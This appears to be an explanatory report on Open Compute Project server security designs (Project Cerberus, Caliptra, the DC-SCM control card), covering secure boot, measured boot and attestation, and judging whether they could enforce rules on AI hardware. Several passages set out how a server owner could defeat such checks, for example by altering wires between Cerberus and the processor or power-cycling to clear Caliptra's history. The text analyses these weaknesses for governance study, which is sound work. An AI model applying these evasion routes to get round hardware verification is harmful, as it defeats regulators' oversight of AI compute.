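# Open Compute Project roots of trust and modular control boards for data-center servers

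## Server firmware, management controllers and roots of trust

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry group whose members publish shared designs for data-center hardware. Three of its designs concern a server's firmware, the low-level software stored on its devices that runs before or beneath the operating system. Project Cerberus is a separate chip that protects the memory that stores firmware. Caliptra is a block of security circuitry that chipmakers build into their own processors. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), or control card, is a replaceable card that holds a server's management computer and usually its main security chip. Cloud companies and their suppliers developed all three so that a server's operator can tell what firmware the machine runs and stop others from altering it. The designs also matter for AI governance, because enforcing rules on the use of AI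 chips requires a trustworthy way to learn what those chips and the machines around them are running.

### Inside an AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current AI server, contains eight graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the AI arithmetic and two Intel Xeon host processors that run the operating system and hand work to the GPUs. Eight network cards connect the machine to the rest of its cluster, and two more carry storage and management traffic.

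Almost all of these parts run their own firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists separate versions for the host processors' boot firmware, the network cards, the solid-state drives, the power supplies, the switches between chips and several small logic chips, one of them on a control card. It has another list for the GPU tray, which includes the tray's own management controller. A system may contain tens or even hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware, often from different manufacturers, according to an estimate in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

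Much of this firmware sits in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. The host processors usually read their first instructions from boot firmware stored in a small flash chip on the board. Anyone who can write to that chip can change what the server does the next time it starts.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer with its own processor, firmware and network connection. It switches the server on and off, reads temperature sensors, keeps an event log and installs firmware updates. An operator with a hundred thousand servers can't send a technician to each one that hangs, so the BMC has to work even when the rest of the server doesn't. It operates separately from the operating system, even when the system is shut down, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023). Operators of NVIDIA's DGX B300 can update the firmware of its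 components through the BMC's network interface without involving the operating system, according to the *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*.

That reach makes the BMC a good target. Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warned that an attacker could use it to control a critical server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. He added that operators frequently overlook its defences (Intelligence Community News, *NSA and CISA release BMC hardening guide*). For an earlier generation of the same product line, NVIDIA recommends connecting the BMC port to a dedicated network behind a firewall.

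### One power-on, step by step

When a technician plugs in a server of this kind, standby power reaches the management side first. A security chip checks the BMC's firmware, and the BMC starts. An administrator then sends a power-on command across the management network, and the BMC brings up the main board. Once the security hardware has checked the boot firmware in flash, the host processors come out of reset and fetch their first instruction. (The order varies between makers, and some servers omit one or more of the checks.)

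The boot firmware then runs in stages. On Dell's PowerEdge servers, an initial boot block runs first, and later modules set up the memory, load drivers and choose a disk to boot from. According to Dell Technologies' *Root of trust*, each module contains a hash of the next one, so it can check that module before handing over control. The last module starts the operating system's loader, and the operating system starts everything its users see. Meanwhile, the GPUs and network cards start their own firmware.

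Each stage determines what runs next, so an attacker who controls early firmware can control everything that runs later. An altered initial boot block, for example, can skip the check on the next module, change a few instructions in memory and continue as normal. The operating system has no independent record of what happened before it started, and it gets much of the information it does have from the altered firmware. Wiping the disk doesn't remove the attacker's code, which is in flash. Some firmware also stays in memory and keeps running beneath the operating system after it has started.

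A chain of checks is only as trustworthy as its first link, which nothing earlier can check. Engineers call this first component a root of trust. Regenscheid defines it as an element that others trust to behave as expected because its misbehaviour cannot be detected. Makers try to justify this trust by keeping the component small, making its first code unchangeable, or isolating it from everything that could modify it.

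The firmware update procedure for NVIDIA's DGX B300 shows how low-level the root-of-trust chips are. A software command resets the BMC and activates its new firmware, and a power cycle through the BMC activates new firmware for the boot process and the GPU tray. To activate new firmware in the external root-of-trust chips, NVIDIA instructs operators to cut mains power to the whole machine.

### Refusing code and recording it

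A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length value, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash therefore identifies a piece of firmware exactly, but it doesn't show who wrote the firmware or whether it is any good.

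A digital signature lets a device check who signed its firmware. The signer has a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key to sign a hash of the firmware. A device with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this firmware. To save space, some devices store only a hash of the public key. The update then includes the full key, which the device hashes and compares with the stored value before using it.

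Secure boot uses signatures to refuse unapproved code: before a stage runs, the device checks its signature against the keys it accepts, and it stops or falls back to another copy if the check fails. Measured boot refuses nothing. Before each stage runs, the stage before it hashes the code and records the result, which engineers call a measurement. The record has to survive tampering by whatever runs later, so the device folds each new measurement $m$ into a protected register $R$ using a hash function $H$:

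$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The bars mean that the device joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Software can add to the register, but until the next reset it can't set the register to a value of its choice. Malicious code that starts third in the sequence therefore can't erase the measurement that the second stage took of it. This protection depends on the root of trust, because malicious code that starts first can falsify every measurement.

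A server's maker might, for example, have signed two versions of its boot firmware. Version 1.9 has a known security hole, which version 2.0 fixes. A third image is a copy of 2.0 that an attacker has modified.

| Image in flash | Secure boot alone | Measured boot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, signed | Runs | Runs, and records the hash of 2.0 |
| 1.9, signed, with the known hole | Runs | Runs, and records the hash of 1.9 |
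| 2.0, modified by an attacker | Refuses to run | Runs, and records an unfamiliar hash |

Server designers generally want both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot checks that the code was signed with an accepted key, but it doesn't block an old, unsafe version that was also signed unless the maker adds a separate check on version numbers. Measured boot records which code ran, so someone who reads the record and knows which hashes to expect can detect an old or modified image, but only after it has run.

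In attestation, a device signs a report of its identity and recorded measurements with a private key that never leaves the device. It sends the report to a verifier, which compares it with expected values. Unlike secure boot, which can work on an isolated machine, attestation needs another party. A rule about AI hardware would presumably provide for one.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or sometimes a firmware equivalent, that stores keys, holds the registers just described and signs their contents on request. It also gives the host a strong identity, because another machine can't produce the same signatures. The TPM keeps the measurements that other components send to it, but it does not by itself stop bad firmware from running. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* requires TPM 2.0 and secure boot support in GB300 systems. A TPM on the main board doesn't directly observe the firmware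 in a network card or a GPU. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* describes a model in which every device has its own root of trust and reports to a platform root of trust, which is responsible for the server as a whole. The TPM usually handles attestation from the server to outside systems.

### The three duties in NIST SP 800-193

NIST Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), is the reference point for most of this work. The final version came out a year after the draft. The guidelines address destructive attacks, because bad firmware can leave a server unable to start, possibly permanently. An attacker who could do that to a whole fleet would cause damage that reinstalling software could not repair.

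The guidelines assign three duties to the devices in a server. Protection means keeping firmware and critical settings intact, chiefly by accepting only updates with a valid signature. Detection means noticing when firmware or settings have become corrupt, for instance by checking them at each start. Recovery means restoring a good copy, either automatically from a backup or with an administrator's help. In the draft, Regenscheid warns that a recovery policy may specify the version that the attacker exploited, in which case the server restores the vulnerable firmware and the attack starts again.

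Under the draft, the three duties apply to each device, but a platform counts as resilient only if all its critical devices meet the guidelines for all three. Critical devices are those the server needs in order to start and regain full function. Devices too simple to protect themselves may rely on a more capable device, which has to meet the guidelines for whatever help it provides.

### Why cloud companies wanted one design

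Facebook started the OCP in 2011 to apply open-source collaboration to hardware, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). Operators of very large data centers form its core, alongside equipment vendors, telecom companies and other buyers. Companies contribute specifications and sometimes complete board designs, which others can build from or modify.

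Microsoft (2017) announced Cerberus, the first of the three, on 8 November 2017 as an extension of Project Olympus, a server design it had already contributed. The company described Cerberus as compliant with SP 800-193, which was then still a draft. Caliptra, backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, followed on 18 October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware* (2022). The control card's specification had reached version 2.0 by 2023. That October, the network company Cloudflare announced a card designed with Lenovo to that version, in *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023). *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) presents Caliptra as a complete security subsystem, whereas version 1.0 covered identity and measurement.

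SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reports that before Caliptra, Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell each put a separate root-of-trust chip in their servers, and there was no standard for building one into the processor. A cloud company buys processors, drives and network cards from many suppliers. If each supplier uses its own root of trust, the buyer has to review every design, support every measurement format and accept the security of the weakest one. Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* gives this inconsistency as the reason for Caliptra. Because Caliptra's design is published, buyers can also inspect the circuitry instead of relying on a supplier's claims about it.

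Cloudflare moved server management onto a standard control card partly to save money. Its main board needed 14 or more layers to support fast processors and memory, but the company could route the BMC and its circuits on 8 or 10 layers of cheaper material. It can also maintain one BMC firmware image for several server models, and reuse the card in a later generation or replace it without redesigning the main board.

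### Protecting an owner and constraining one

A governance retrofit is a mechanism added to AI hardware after it has been designed or deployed, to report on or limit its use. It might log how many accelerators a server runs, or withhold full performance until the operator shows a licence. Purpose-built schemes can do more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a dedicated guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure and includes an example that counts arithmetic operations across several accelerators. Such hardware takes years to reach data centers, which is much of the appeal of starting with parts that servers already contain.

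In the OCP's model of secure boot, the system owner sets the policy on whose signatures the server will accept. The draft of SP 800-193 makes a similar division, in which the manufacturer usually vouches that an update is authentic and the owner usually decides whether to install it. This is sensible if the threat is a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. But if a regulator wants every large AI server to run particular logging firmware, the owner, who controls the signature policy, may have a reason to remove it.

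Some devices accept an unsigned firmware update if a person at the machine authorises it, for example by pressing a button or setting a jumper. Regenscheid acknowledges that this exposes them to rogue administrators and leaves the necessary physical safeguards outside the scope of the document. A company can lock its data center against outsiders, but a regulator can't rely on that lock because the company controls who can enter.

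These designs may offer some protection against a server's owner. Microsoft intended Cerberus to help resist threats that included malicious insiders with administrative privileges or access to the hardware, and some defences against a dishonest technician would also hinder the technician's employer. But the employer has more resources, including spare parts, time, and authority over the people who would otherwise report the tampering. Identity keys are more promising. The external root-of-trust chips in NVIDIA's systems carry certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and NVIDIA does not support replacements from anyone else. An owner who can't extract the private key, or get NVIDIA to certify another, can't easily forge a report from such a chip. The owner can still decline to send a report, or send one from a compliant server while a different server does the work.

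If servers from many makers use the same roots of trust and the same connector for the control card, a regulator could write one technical requirement instead of one for each maker, and one verifier could check all the servers. But the control card exists so that operators can change management and security hardware without touching the processors, which means an owner could also replace a card that enforces a rule with one that doesn't. How much that matters depends on whether the rest of the server can detect the replacement and whether anyone other than the owner finds out.

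## Project Cerberus: a separate chip that guards firmware storage

A server's ability to detect tampering depends partly on where its root of trust sits. Microsoft put Project Cerberus on the wires between a processor and the flash memory that holds its firmware, so the processor's first instructions have to pass through Cerberus. Engineers call Cerberus a discrete root of trust because it is a separate chip on the board, unlike an integrated root of trust, which sits inside the chip it serves.

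The wires form a serial peripheral interface (SPI) bus, a simple connection that many devices use to load their start-up code. Microsoft's first draft covered the main board's firmware, including the BMC's, and the company hoped to extend the design later to drives, network cards and GPUs.

### Checking firmware at start-up

Cerberus decides what to allow by consulting a signed file called a platform firmware manifest. According to *Project Cerberus*, a draft specification from Microsoft (Weimer and Hamdy, 2021), the manifest lists every firmware version that a particular processor may run. For each version, it gives the expected hashes and the flash addresses they cover. It also marks the regions where firmware keeps changeable settings, which Cerberus can't compare with a fixed hash. Finally, it specifies the value that unused flash should contain, so that Cerberus can check there for hidden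 data.

A typical start goes as follows:

1. Cerberus starts its own firmware and holds the processor in reset.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
3. It reads the processor's flash, hashes the listed regions and compares the results with the manifest.
4. If they match an allowed version, it records the result and releases the processor, which then reads its firmware through Cerberus.

Boards differ in how they connect the reset signal. On some, Cerberus leaves the processor running without access to flash during the check, then resets it briefly. On others, it can only notify the processor that a check will happen at the next reset.

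Cerberus stays on the bus after start-up. Each SPI command begins with a code for the operation, such as read, write or erase, so Cerberus can let reads through and block writes to protected regions. Malware that takes over the operating system therefore can't simply overwrite the boot firmware.

When a check fails, Cerberus prevents the processor from starting if it is under what Weimer and Hamdy call an active policy. Under a passive policy, it records the failure and lets the processor start. A second signed file, the platform configuration data, sets the policy, so anyone who relies on Cerberus to enforce a rule also needs to know what that file contains.

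### One update accepted and one refused

Suppose a cloud company wants to update a server's boot firmware from version 2.0 to 2.1. It first signs a new manifest that lists both versions. Cerberus accepts the manifest only if its signature is valid, its platform name matches the old manifest's, and its manifest version number is higher than the old one's.

The company's management software then writes firmware 2.1 to flash. An undated technical guide, also titled *Project Cerberus*, distinguishes three areas: a staging area for new images, an active area from which the processor starts, and a recovery area with a spare copy. Cerberus hashes the staged image, finds it in the manifest and makes it the active firmware. On most processors the change takes effect at the next reset. Once 2.1 has proved reliable, the company can issue another manifest that omits 2.0. (It should update the spare copy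 first, because Cerberus checks that against the manifest too.)

An attacker who gains control of the operating system could stage version 1.9, the signed but unsafe image from the earlier example. Secure boot alone would accept it, but Cerberus rejects it because the manifest has no entry for 1.9, and the server keeps running 2.1. Depending on the manifest, Cerberus may also erase or restore the settings regions in case the attacker changed them. The attacker could try to reinstall an old manifest that allowed 1.9, but Cerberus would reject it because that manifest's own version number is too low.

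If the active image becomes corrupt, the hash check fails at the next start and Cerberus restores the spare copy. Some boards also support a watchdog, a timer that triggers recovery if the processor fails to start properly. This helps when firmware has a valid hash but doesn't work.

### Identity and the challenge protocol

According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, every Cerberus chip has a unique identity, backed by a chain of certificates that leads to a Microsoft certificate authority. Microsoft says nobody can clone this identity. The chip uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) method to derive its keys from a built-in secret and the code it boots.

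Cerberus keeps up to five measurement registers, which work like those in a TPM. The first covers Cerberus's own firmware. Two more cover its manifests and the results of its checks. The processor can use the remaining two for its own measurements.

The platform root of trust can use the Cerberus Challenge Protocol to query other devices in the server. The configuration file tells it which devices to expect and how to reach them, and a component firmware manifest gives the acceptable answers. As Weimer and Hamdy describe it, an exchange with a network card would work like this:

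1. Cerberus asks for the hashes of the card's certificates, and skips any that it has already checked.
2. It fetches the others, confirms that it trusts the authority at the top of the chain, and verifies each signature down to the card's attestation key.
3. It sends a challenge that includes a random number.
4. The card returns its first register, signed with that key. The random number prevents it from replaying an old answer.
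5. Cerberus compares the value with the component manifest.

If the card fails, Cerberus can cut its power, but only if the board has a power controller that Cerberus can command. Otherwise it can only report the failure. (The more widely used SPDM protocol does a similar job.)

The protocol has another command, Message Unseal, that is more interesting for governance. It lets a verifier send a server a secret that the server can use only while its Cerberus chip holds the expected measurements. The verifier picks a random seed and derives two keys from it, $K_e$ for encryption and $K_s$ for authentication. It encrypts the secret with $K_e$ to get a ciphertext $C$, writes the required register values into a policy $P$, and computes

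$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}(K_s,\; C \,\|\, P)$$

HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. The verifier encrypts the seed so that only this Cerberus chip can read it, then sends it with $C$, $P$ and $t$. The chip derives the same keys, checks $t$, and compares $P$ with its registers. If everything matches, the chip releases $K_e$, and the server decrypts the secret.

Weimer and Hamdy suggest this for a secret that the system needs to function normally. A regulator could in principle use it to issue short-lived licences to servers with approved firmware. However, the verifier must know the exact register values, so every legitimate firmware update requires a new package. Each secret is also good for only one use, because Cerberus will release the same key again to anyone who resubmits the package. The scheme restrains an owner only if the owner can't modify the server's software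 to work without the secret.

In Azure, Microsoft also runs the verifier, its Host Attestation Service, which checks each server's measurements and determines whether the machine may join the fleet and run customers' work. An outside organization could use the same measurements, but it would currently have to accept Microsoft's certification of chips in Microsoft's own data centers.

### Insiders and exposed wires

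Microsoft listed four threats that Cerberus could help to counter in 2017:

- insiders with administrative privileges or access to the hardware
- hackers and malware that exploit bugs in the operating system, an application or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines)
- supply-chain attacks during manufacturing, assembly or transit
- compromised firmware files

The company's current page repeats the list, including insiders with access to the hardware, but narrows the third item to "certain types" of supply-chain attack.

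How well Cerberus stops such an insider depends on the attack. A technician might clip a programming tool onto the flash chip and overwrite its contents. Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats* (2020) lists this among the attacks that secure boot and attestation should detect at the next start. Cerberus should catch it because it hashes the flash before the processor runs, and it should catch a swapped flash chip for the same reason. If someone replaces Cerberus itself with a lookalike, the replacement won't have the original's private key, so a verifier that keeps an inventory of its chips can detect the swap.

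The wires between Cerberus and the processor are harder to defend. A processor that doesn't check firmware itself can't verify that the data on those wires came from Cerberus. Someone who alters the board there could, in principle, let Cerberus check an approved image and then send the processor a different one. Cerberus would then sign a report that correctly describes the approved image instead of the firmware the processor is running.

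The OCP's threat document puts attacks on the buses out of scope and deals with modified circuit boards by assuming that the data center is physically secure. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public review, describes an external platform root of trust as impeding remote attackers, but its threat model explicitly assumes that a physically present attacker can bypass it. The proposed remedy relies on an integrated root of trust that records measurements of early firmware inside the processor's package, where altered wiring can't redirect them.

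A server can use Cerberus together with Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware from inside the processor. According to the technical guide, Boot Guard can mitigate attacks on the bus, which Cerberus can't do by itself. But Boot Guard covers only the host's firmware, while Cerberus also covers the BMC and other devices.

Microsoft's claim about insiders therefore seems fair when the insider is an administrator with a password or a technician who reprograms a chip, but it is much weaker against someone with a workshop and several spare boards. A regulator worried about the company itself would need inspections or a second check inside the processor.

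In 2022, Russinovich and Kelly argued in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* that cryptography should protect all the connections between chips. They also announced Project Kirkland, in which Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel used only firmware updates to secure the link between a processor and its TPM. Kirkland doesn't protect the flash bus, but it shows that engineers can sometimes make a connection more secure without rewiring the board.

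### Google's Titan

Google's Titan chip also sits between a processor and its flash. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, report that Google tried Titan with the boot firmware of Intel-based machines, BMCs and a network card. Titan can check all the contents of a flash chip, including sections whose format it can't parse, as long as it has the intended values.

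McCune and Altherr contrast this position with that of a TPM, which a server doesn't have to use until some software needs a key from it. A server with Titan, however, can't load its boot firmware without going through the chip, which can also hold the board in reset at any time. Cerberus also controls access to flash and the reset signal.

Google was more candid in its paper about the drawbacks of this design than Microsoft was in its announcements. SPI was not designed for a chip in the middle, so Google ran the bus more slowly to give Titan time to make decisions, and the first read of the firmware took longer. Titan could prepare an update in a second copy of the firmware while the server kept running, but this took about twice the flash space. Network cards have to start in time for the host to find them, and Google narrowly met that deadline. McCune and Altherr give no figures for the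 delays, so it's hard to judge how much the delays would matter on a current AI server.

### The OCP specifications of 2020

In November 2020 the OCP released version 1.0 of its root-of-trust specifications, which cover secure boot, attestation by peripherals and the threats in scope. The main idea the OCP took from Cerberus is probably the hierarchy of device and platform roots of trust. The OCP calls these "active component" and "platform active" roots of trust. Weimer and Hamdy use the same two terms in a document that dates its initial draft to October 2018.

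Open Compute Project's *Secure Boot* covers all the changeable firmware in a system's devices, and one of its methods uses a manifest with a table of hashes, much as Cerberus does. Engineers from Microsoft and Google contributed to Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components*. In January 2026, the GitHub contributor fdamato (2026) opened a revision that discusses wording to let platforms use message formats from SPDM or the Cerberus protocol.

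The Open Compute Project's *Platform Security Overview* (2021), an unfinished draft, allows designers to use a discrete chip such as Titan or Cerberus, an integrated root of trust, or both. The OCP did not require a chip on the flash bus, which made the specifications easier to adopt. But a regulator can't tell from the phrase "compliant with OCP root-of-trust requirements" whether anything can stop a processor from starting.

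Several chip companies, including Xilinx, Rambus and Aspeed, announced early support (Korolov, 2020, *Open Compute Project Releases Hardware Root of Trust Spec for Data Centers*). The OCP also planned bronze, silver and gold security badges but had dropped them by 2022. Lagar-Cavilla (2022), in *Setting the Security Standard*, explained that nobody wanted anything but gold and that the same scheme didn't suit everyone.

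### Cerberus in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft published the Cerberus source code in March 2020, and in May Microsoft (2020) expected products to reach the market that year. According to the repository's guide, *Project Cerberus* (2020), most of the code is independent of any particular chip, and a manufacturer has to adapt it to its own hardware to build a product. The Linux version is only for development and testing.

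Microsoft still presents Cerberus as part of Azure's security and has moved its code into a newer chip, the Azure Integrated HSM. A hardware security module (HSM) stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them to other software. *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, public by April 2026, is based on Project Cerberus and includes its hardware-independent core. Microsoft plans to install the HSM in every new server in its data centers. One of the HSM's processors handles secure boot and attestation, but Microsoft's description doesn't mention filtering the flash bus. The HSM is therefore stronger evidence that Microsoft still uses the Cerberus software than that every new server contains the original chip.

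Microsoft also worked with the chipmaker Nuvoton on Hydra, a BMC with an integrated root of trust, announced in 2022. Russinovich and Kelly credited Cerberus with protecting the BMC's firmware in Azure, but wrote that the BMC now needed secure links to an external root of trust, as Microsoft tried to restrict administrators with physical access. Hydra's root of trust controls which of the BMC's internal security functions the rest of the BMC can use. For example, it can grant temporary access to a debugging interface only after the BMC has attested to its state. It is unclear whether Hydra is now widely used.

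### Adding Cerberus to an existing server

Cerberus has to sit between the processor and its flash, so adding it to a finished board would mean breaking the existing connection and routing it through the new chip. The reset signal is a bigger obstacle. McCune and Altherr found that connecting Titan to the board's reset logic departed further from existing designs than the SPI wiring did. Cerberus also needs a connection to the BMC or other devices to query them, and a suitable power controller to switch them off.

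Each platform also needs its own manifests, with the right addresses and hashes for its firmware. If the flash chip is incompatible, the 2020 code lets the server start in bypass mode and never activates protection. The problem extends beyond Cerberus. According to OpenPRoT, an open-source project for platform root-of-trust firmware, makers often design roots of trust for one target platform with custom interfaces, which makes changing supplier slow and costly.

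A laboratory could probably modify a few boards by hand, but modifying thousands of AI servers this way would be impractical. So manufacturers have to plan for the chip, although they don't have to install it in every unit. Google designed boards that could work without Titan, or with Titan installed but not on the flash path, and later saw this as a way to let users supply their own security module. The OCP's draft overview likewise allows the platform root of trust to be on a DC-SCM control card.

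Servers that already contain Cerberus are a better target for a retrofit, because a new manifest can change which firmware they accept without changing the hardware. For example, the manifest could require a BMC version that logs how many accelerators are installed. Cerberus would guard that firmware, and researchers have built a prototype that adds a lock with user authentication. But Cerberus cannot count a GPU's computations, and whoever controls the manifest-signing key can withdraw the requirement in the next update.

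## Caliptra: a root of trust built into each chip

Project Cerberus can check the firmware stored in flash, but it can't confirm what the processor receives. Caliptra is built into the chip that receives the firmware, such as a host processor, an AI accelerator, a network chip or a drive controller. Caliptra has its own small processor, memory and firmware. Each Caliptra is the root of trust only for the chip that contains it, so one server could hold many of them.

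The Open Compute Project publishes Caliptra's major specifications. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, hosts the code and documentation, including the version 2.0 specification. Chipmakers are supposed to use the published circuit design and firmware unchanged. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern chip. It starts and creates its keys in under 200 milliseconds, then mostly waits for requests.

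### A deliberately narrow job

The core of Caliptra provides identity, measurement and attestation. It stores measurements of the code and settings that the larger chip loads, and signs reports of them with keys unique to that chip. Like Cerberus, it cannot observe the computations an accelerator performs.

CHIPS Alliance deliberately kept Caliptra's scope small because competing companies found it hard to agree on a common set of functions, and a short list was easier to adopt. The project prioritizes devices that handle customers' unencrypted data, above all host processors. Version 2.0 extends the scope to BMCs, hard disks, memory modules and power supplies.

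The project's narrow scope leaves the physical layout of the circuits, the defences built into that layout, factory testing and security certification to the chipmaker. Two chips with the same Caliptra design could therefore differ in how hard they are to attack.

### From a secret in the fuses to a firmware key

Caliptra creates its identity with the DICE method, which the Cerberus chip also uses. It starts from a random 512-bit seed that the factory stores in scrambled form in the chip's fuses, bits that can be set once and never reset. At each cold boot (a start from power-off), Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed to obtain the device secret, derives the first key from it, and then erases the secret. Software can never read the secret. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* strictly forbids any software that can change from accessing it.

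Caliptra then derives a series of key pairs, each of which depends on more information than the one before:

- The initial device identity, or IDevID, depends only on the device secret. The chipmaker certifies this key at the factory, and it stays the same for the life of the chip.
- The local device identity, or LDevID, also depends on up to 256 bits of "field entropy", random data that an owner can burn into the fuses after delivery.
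- The first-stage key also depends on the hash of Caliptra's first-stage firmware and on the chip's security state, which includes whether its debugging interface is locked and whose keys approve its firmware.
- The runtime key also depends on the hash of the runtime firmware, which handles requests once the chip is up.

Behind each key pair is a secret value. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) calls the value derived from the device secret and the first measured code a compound device identifier. Write $U$ for the device secret, $E$ for the field entropy, $S$ for the security state, and $F$ and $R$ for the first-stage and runtime firmware. Leaving out some labels and intermediate steps, the derivation is

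$$
\begin{aligned}
c_I &= \mathrm{HMAC}(U,\ \text{fixed label}) \\
c_L &= \mathrm{HMAC}(c_I,\ E) \\
c_F &= \mathrm{HMAC}(c_L,\ S \,\|\, H(F)) \\
c_R &= \mathrm{HMAC}(c_F,\ H(R))
\end{aligned}
$$

HMAC is the keyed hash from the Cerberus example, and its first input here is the key. Caliptra uses each $c$ as the seed for a key pair, so the same inputs always give the same keys. The runtime firmware receives $c_R$, but the first-stage firmware doesn't pass it $c_F$. Because $c_F$ can't practically be calculated from $c_R$, an attacker who takes over the runtime firmware doesn't learn the earlier secrets.

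The private key at each stage signs a certificate for the next public key. The IDevID key signs the LDevID certificate, the LDevID key signs the first-stage certificate, and the first-stage key signs the runtime certificate. The first-stage and runtime certificates also contain the hashes of the firmware they cover. A verifier that trusts the chipmaker can follow the signatures from the chipmaker's certificate down to the running firmware.

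The LDevID exists because nobody can renew an IDevID. If a thief copies the device secret before the chip reaches its buyer, the thief can impersonate the chip for as long as anyone accepts that identity. A buyer can guard against this by burning field entropy into the chip during a secure installation, recording the new LDevID, and then accepting only that LDevID from that chip. The thief doesn't know the field entropy, so they can't derive the new key. CHIPS Alliance warns that the buyer can't rely on the IDevID alone to confirm the new key during installation, since the thief may have the IDevID.

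This protects the owner against supply-chain attacks. It protects a regulator less, because the owner burns in the field entropy and records the result. A regulator who wanted to rely on LDevIDs would probably need to witness the installation or trust someone who did.

The factory is another weak point. With version 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the chipmaker's certificate authority could request a certificate for their own key and obtain one for a device that wasn't a Caliptra. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests. It also lets the chip generate its own seed during manufacturing, so no outside machine has to supply one. The verifier must still trust the chipmaker, which could knowingly certify a false device.

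### One update, two keys

Suppose an accelerator's Caliptra is running version 5 of its runtime firmware and the owner installs version 6. Both versions are validly signed, and the first-stage firmware doesn't change. The values below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of runtime firmware | 7c1e | b093 |
| IDevID public key | 52aa | 52aa |
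| LDevID public key | 9f07 | 9f07 |
| First-stage public key | e6b4 | e6b4 |
| Runtime public key | 18d3 | c75f |
| Runtime certificate | Links key 18d3 to hash 7c1e | Links key c75f to hash b093 |

The new hash changes $c_R$, which changes the runtime key. The first-stage firmware then issues a certificate that links the new key to the new hash. Version 6 can't impersonate version 5, even with a copy of the old certificate, because it would need the private key that matches 18d3. Deriving that key requires $c_F$, which version 6 never receives.

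Changing an input to one key also changes every key derived from it. New first-stage firmware changes the first-stage and runtime keys, and new field entropy changes those keys and the LDevID. Caliptra erases its secrets before anyone can open its debugging interface, so an owner can't use that interface to read the production keys.

The accelerator's main firmware isn't part of this chain. Its measurements enter through a service called the DICE Protection Environment, where Caliptra derives further keys from its runtime secret and the measurements it holds for the rest of the chip. If the accelerator loads different firmware, its key and certificate at this level change. When another processor in the chip answers a query over SPDM, the standard protocol for these exchanges, it can have Caliptra sign with one of these keys.

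A hash describes code as it was when the chip loaded it, so if an attacker exploits a bug in version 5 while it is running, the hash is still 7c1e and the key is still 18d3. A verifier would have to know that version 5 has the bug and stop accepting it.

### Updates without a restart

Cloud companies don't like to restart servers that are running customers' work, so Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the chip stays on. This makes measurement harder. One device might start with version A, move to a vulnerable version B, and then move to C, while another goes straight from A to C. A record of only the first and current versions would be the same for both, although an attacker could have used the vulnerability in B to tamper with the first device.

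Caliptra therefore keeps measurements in pairs of registers. One holds the current measurement, and the other accumulates every measurement since the last cold boot, using the same hash-and-extend method as a TPM. The device also supplies a log, which the verifier replays to check that it produces the accumulated value. Malicious code in version B could alter some other measurements kept in ordinary memory, but it couldn't remove its own hash from the accumulated register. Caliptra keeps similar histories for other components in the chip, with a counter that goes up each time one of them restarts or its firmware changes.

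This would be useful against an owner who ran unapproved firmware for a week and then switched back to the approved version. But the registers lose their contents when the power goes off. The owner could cut the power, start the chip with the unapproved firmware, and cut the power again before the next check. The history covers only the time since the last cold boot, so a verifier that checks once a month can miss unapproved firmware that ran between checks.

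### Passive mode: the host chip reports on itself

Caliptra's first versions worked only in what the project now calls passive mode. In this mode, the larger chip, or host chip, has its own start-up code and often its own security processor, which boots alongside Caliptra. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) show a boot sequence in which the host's root of trust sends measurements to Caliptra, and Caliptra creates an identity for the chip.

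The host's unchangeable start-up code waits for Caliptra to become ready and loads Caliptra's firmware, which Caliptra checks. The start-up code then hashes the next piece of the host's firmware, sends the hash to Caliptra as a measurement and runs that piece. Each piece then hashes and runs the next. Caliptra can accept up to eight measurements before its own runtime firmware starts. If the host has more than eight to send by then, it must disable attestation until the next cold boot, because the record would be incomplete.

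Caliptra controls which firmware it runs itself, and the host controls everything else. The report is accurate if the host's start-up code hashes the image it actually runs. If the host hashes one image and runs another, Caliptra signs the wrong hash and cannot detect the mismatch. The threat table in CHIPS Alliance's online text of version 2.1 lists a host chip that sends manipulated measurements, and the mitigations column is blank.

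A chip that uses Caliptra passively may still block unapproved firmware, because the chipmaker's own secure boot can do that. Caliptra can help by checking signatures when the host requests it. Version 1.2 added commands for checking firmware against a signed list, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. The host's code still controls what happens with the result.

### Subsystem mode: Caliptra authorises the firmware

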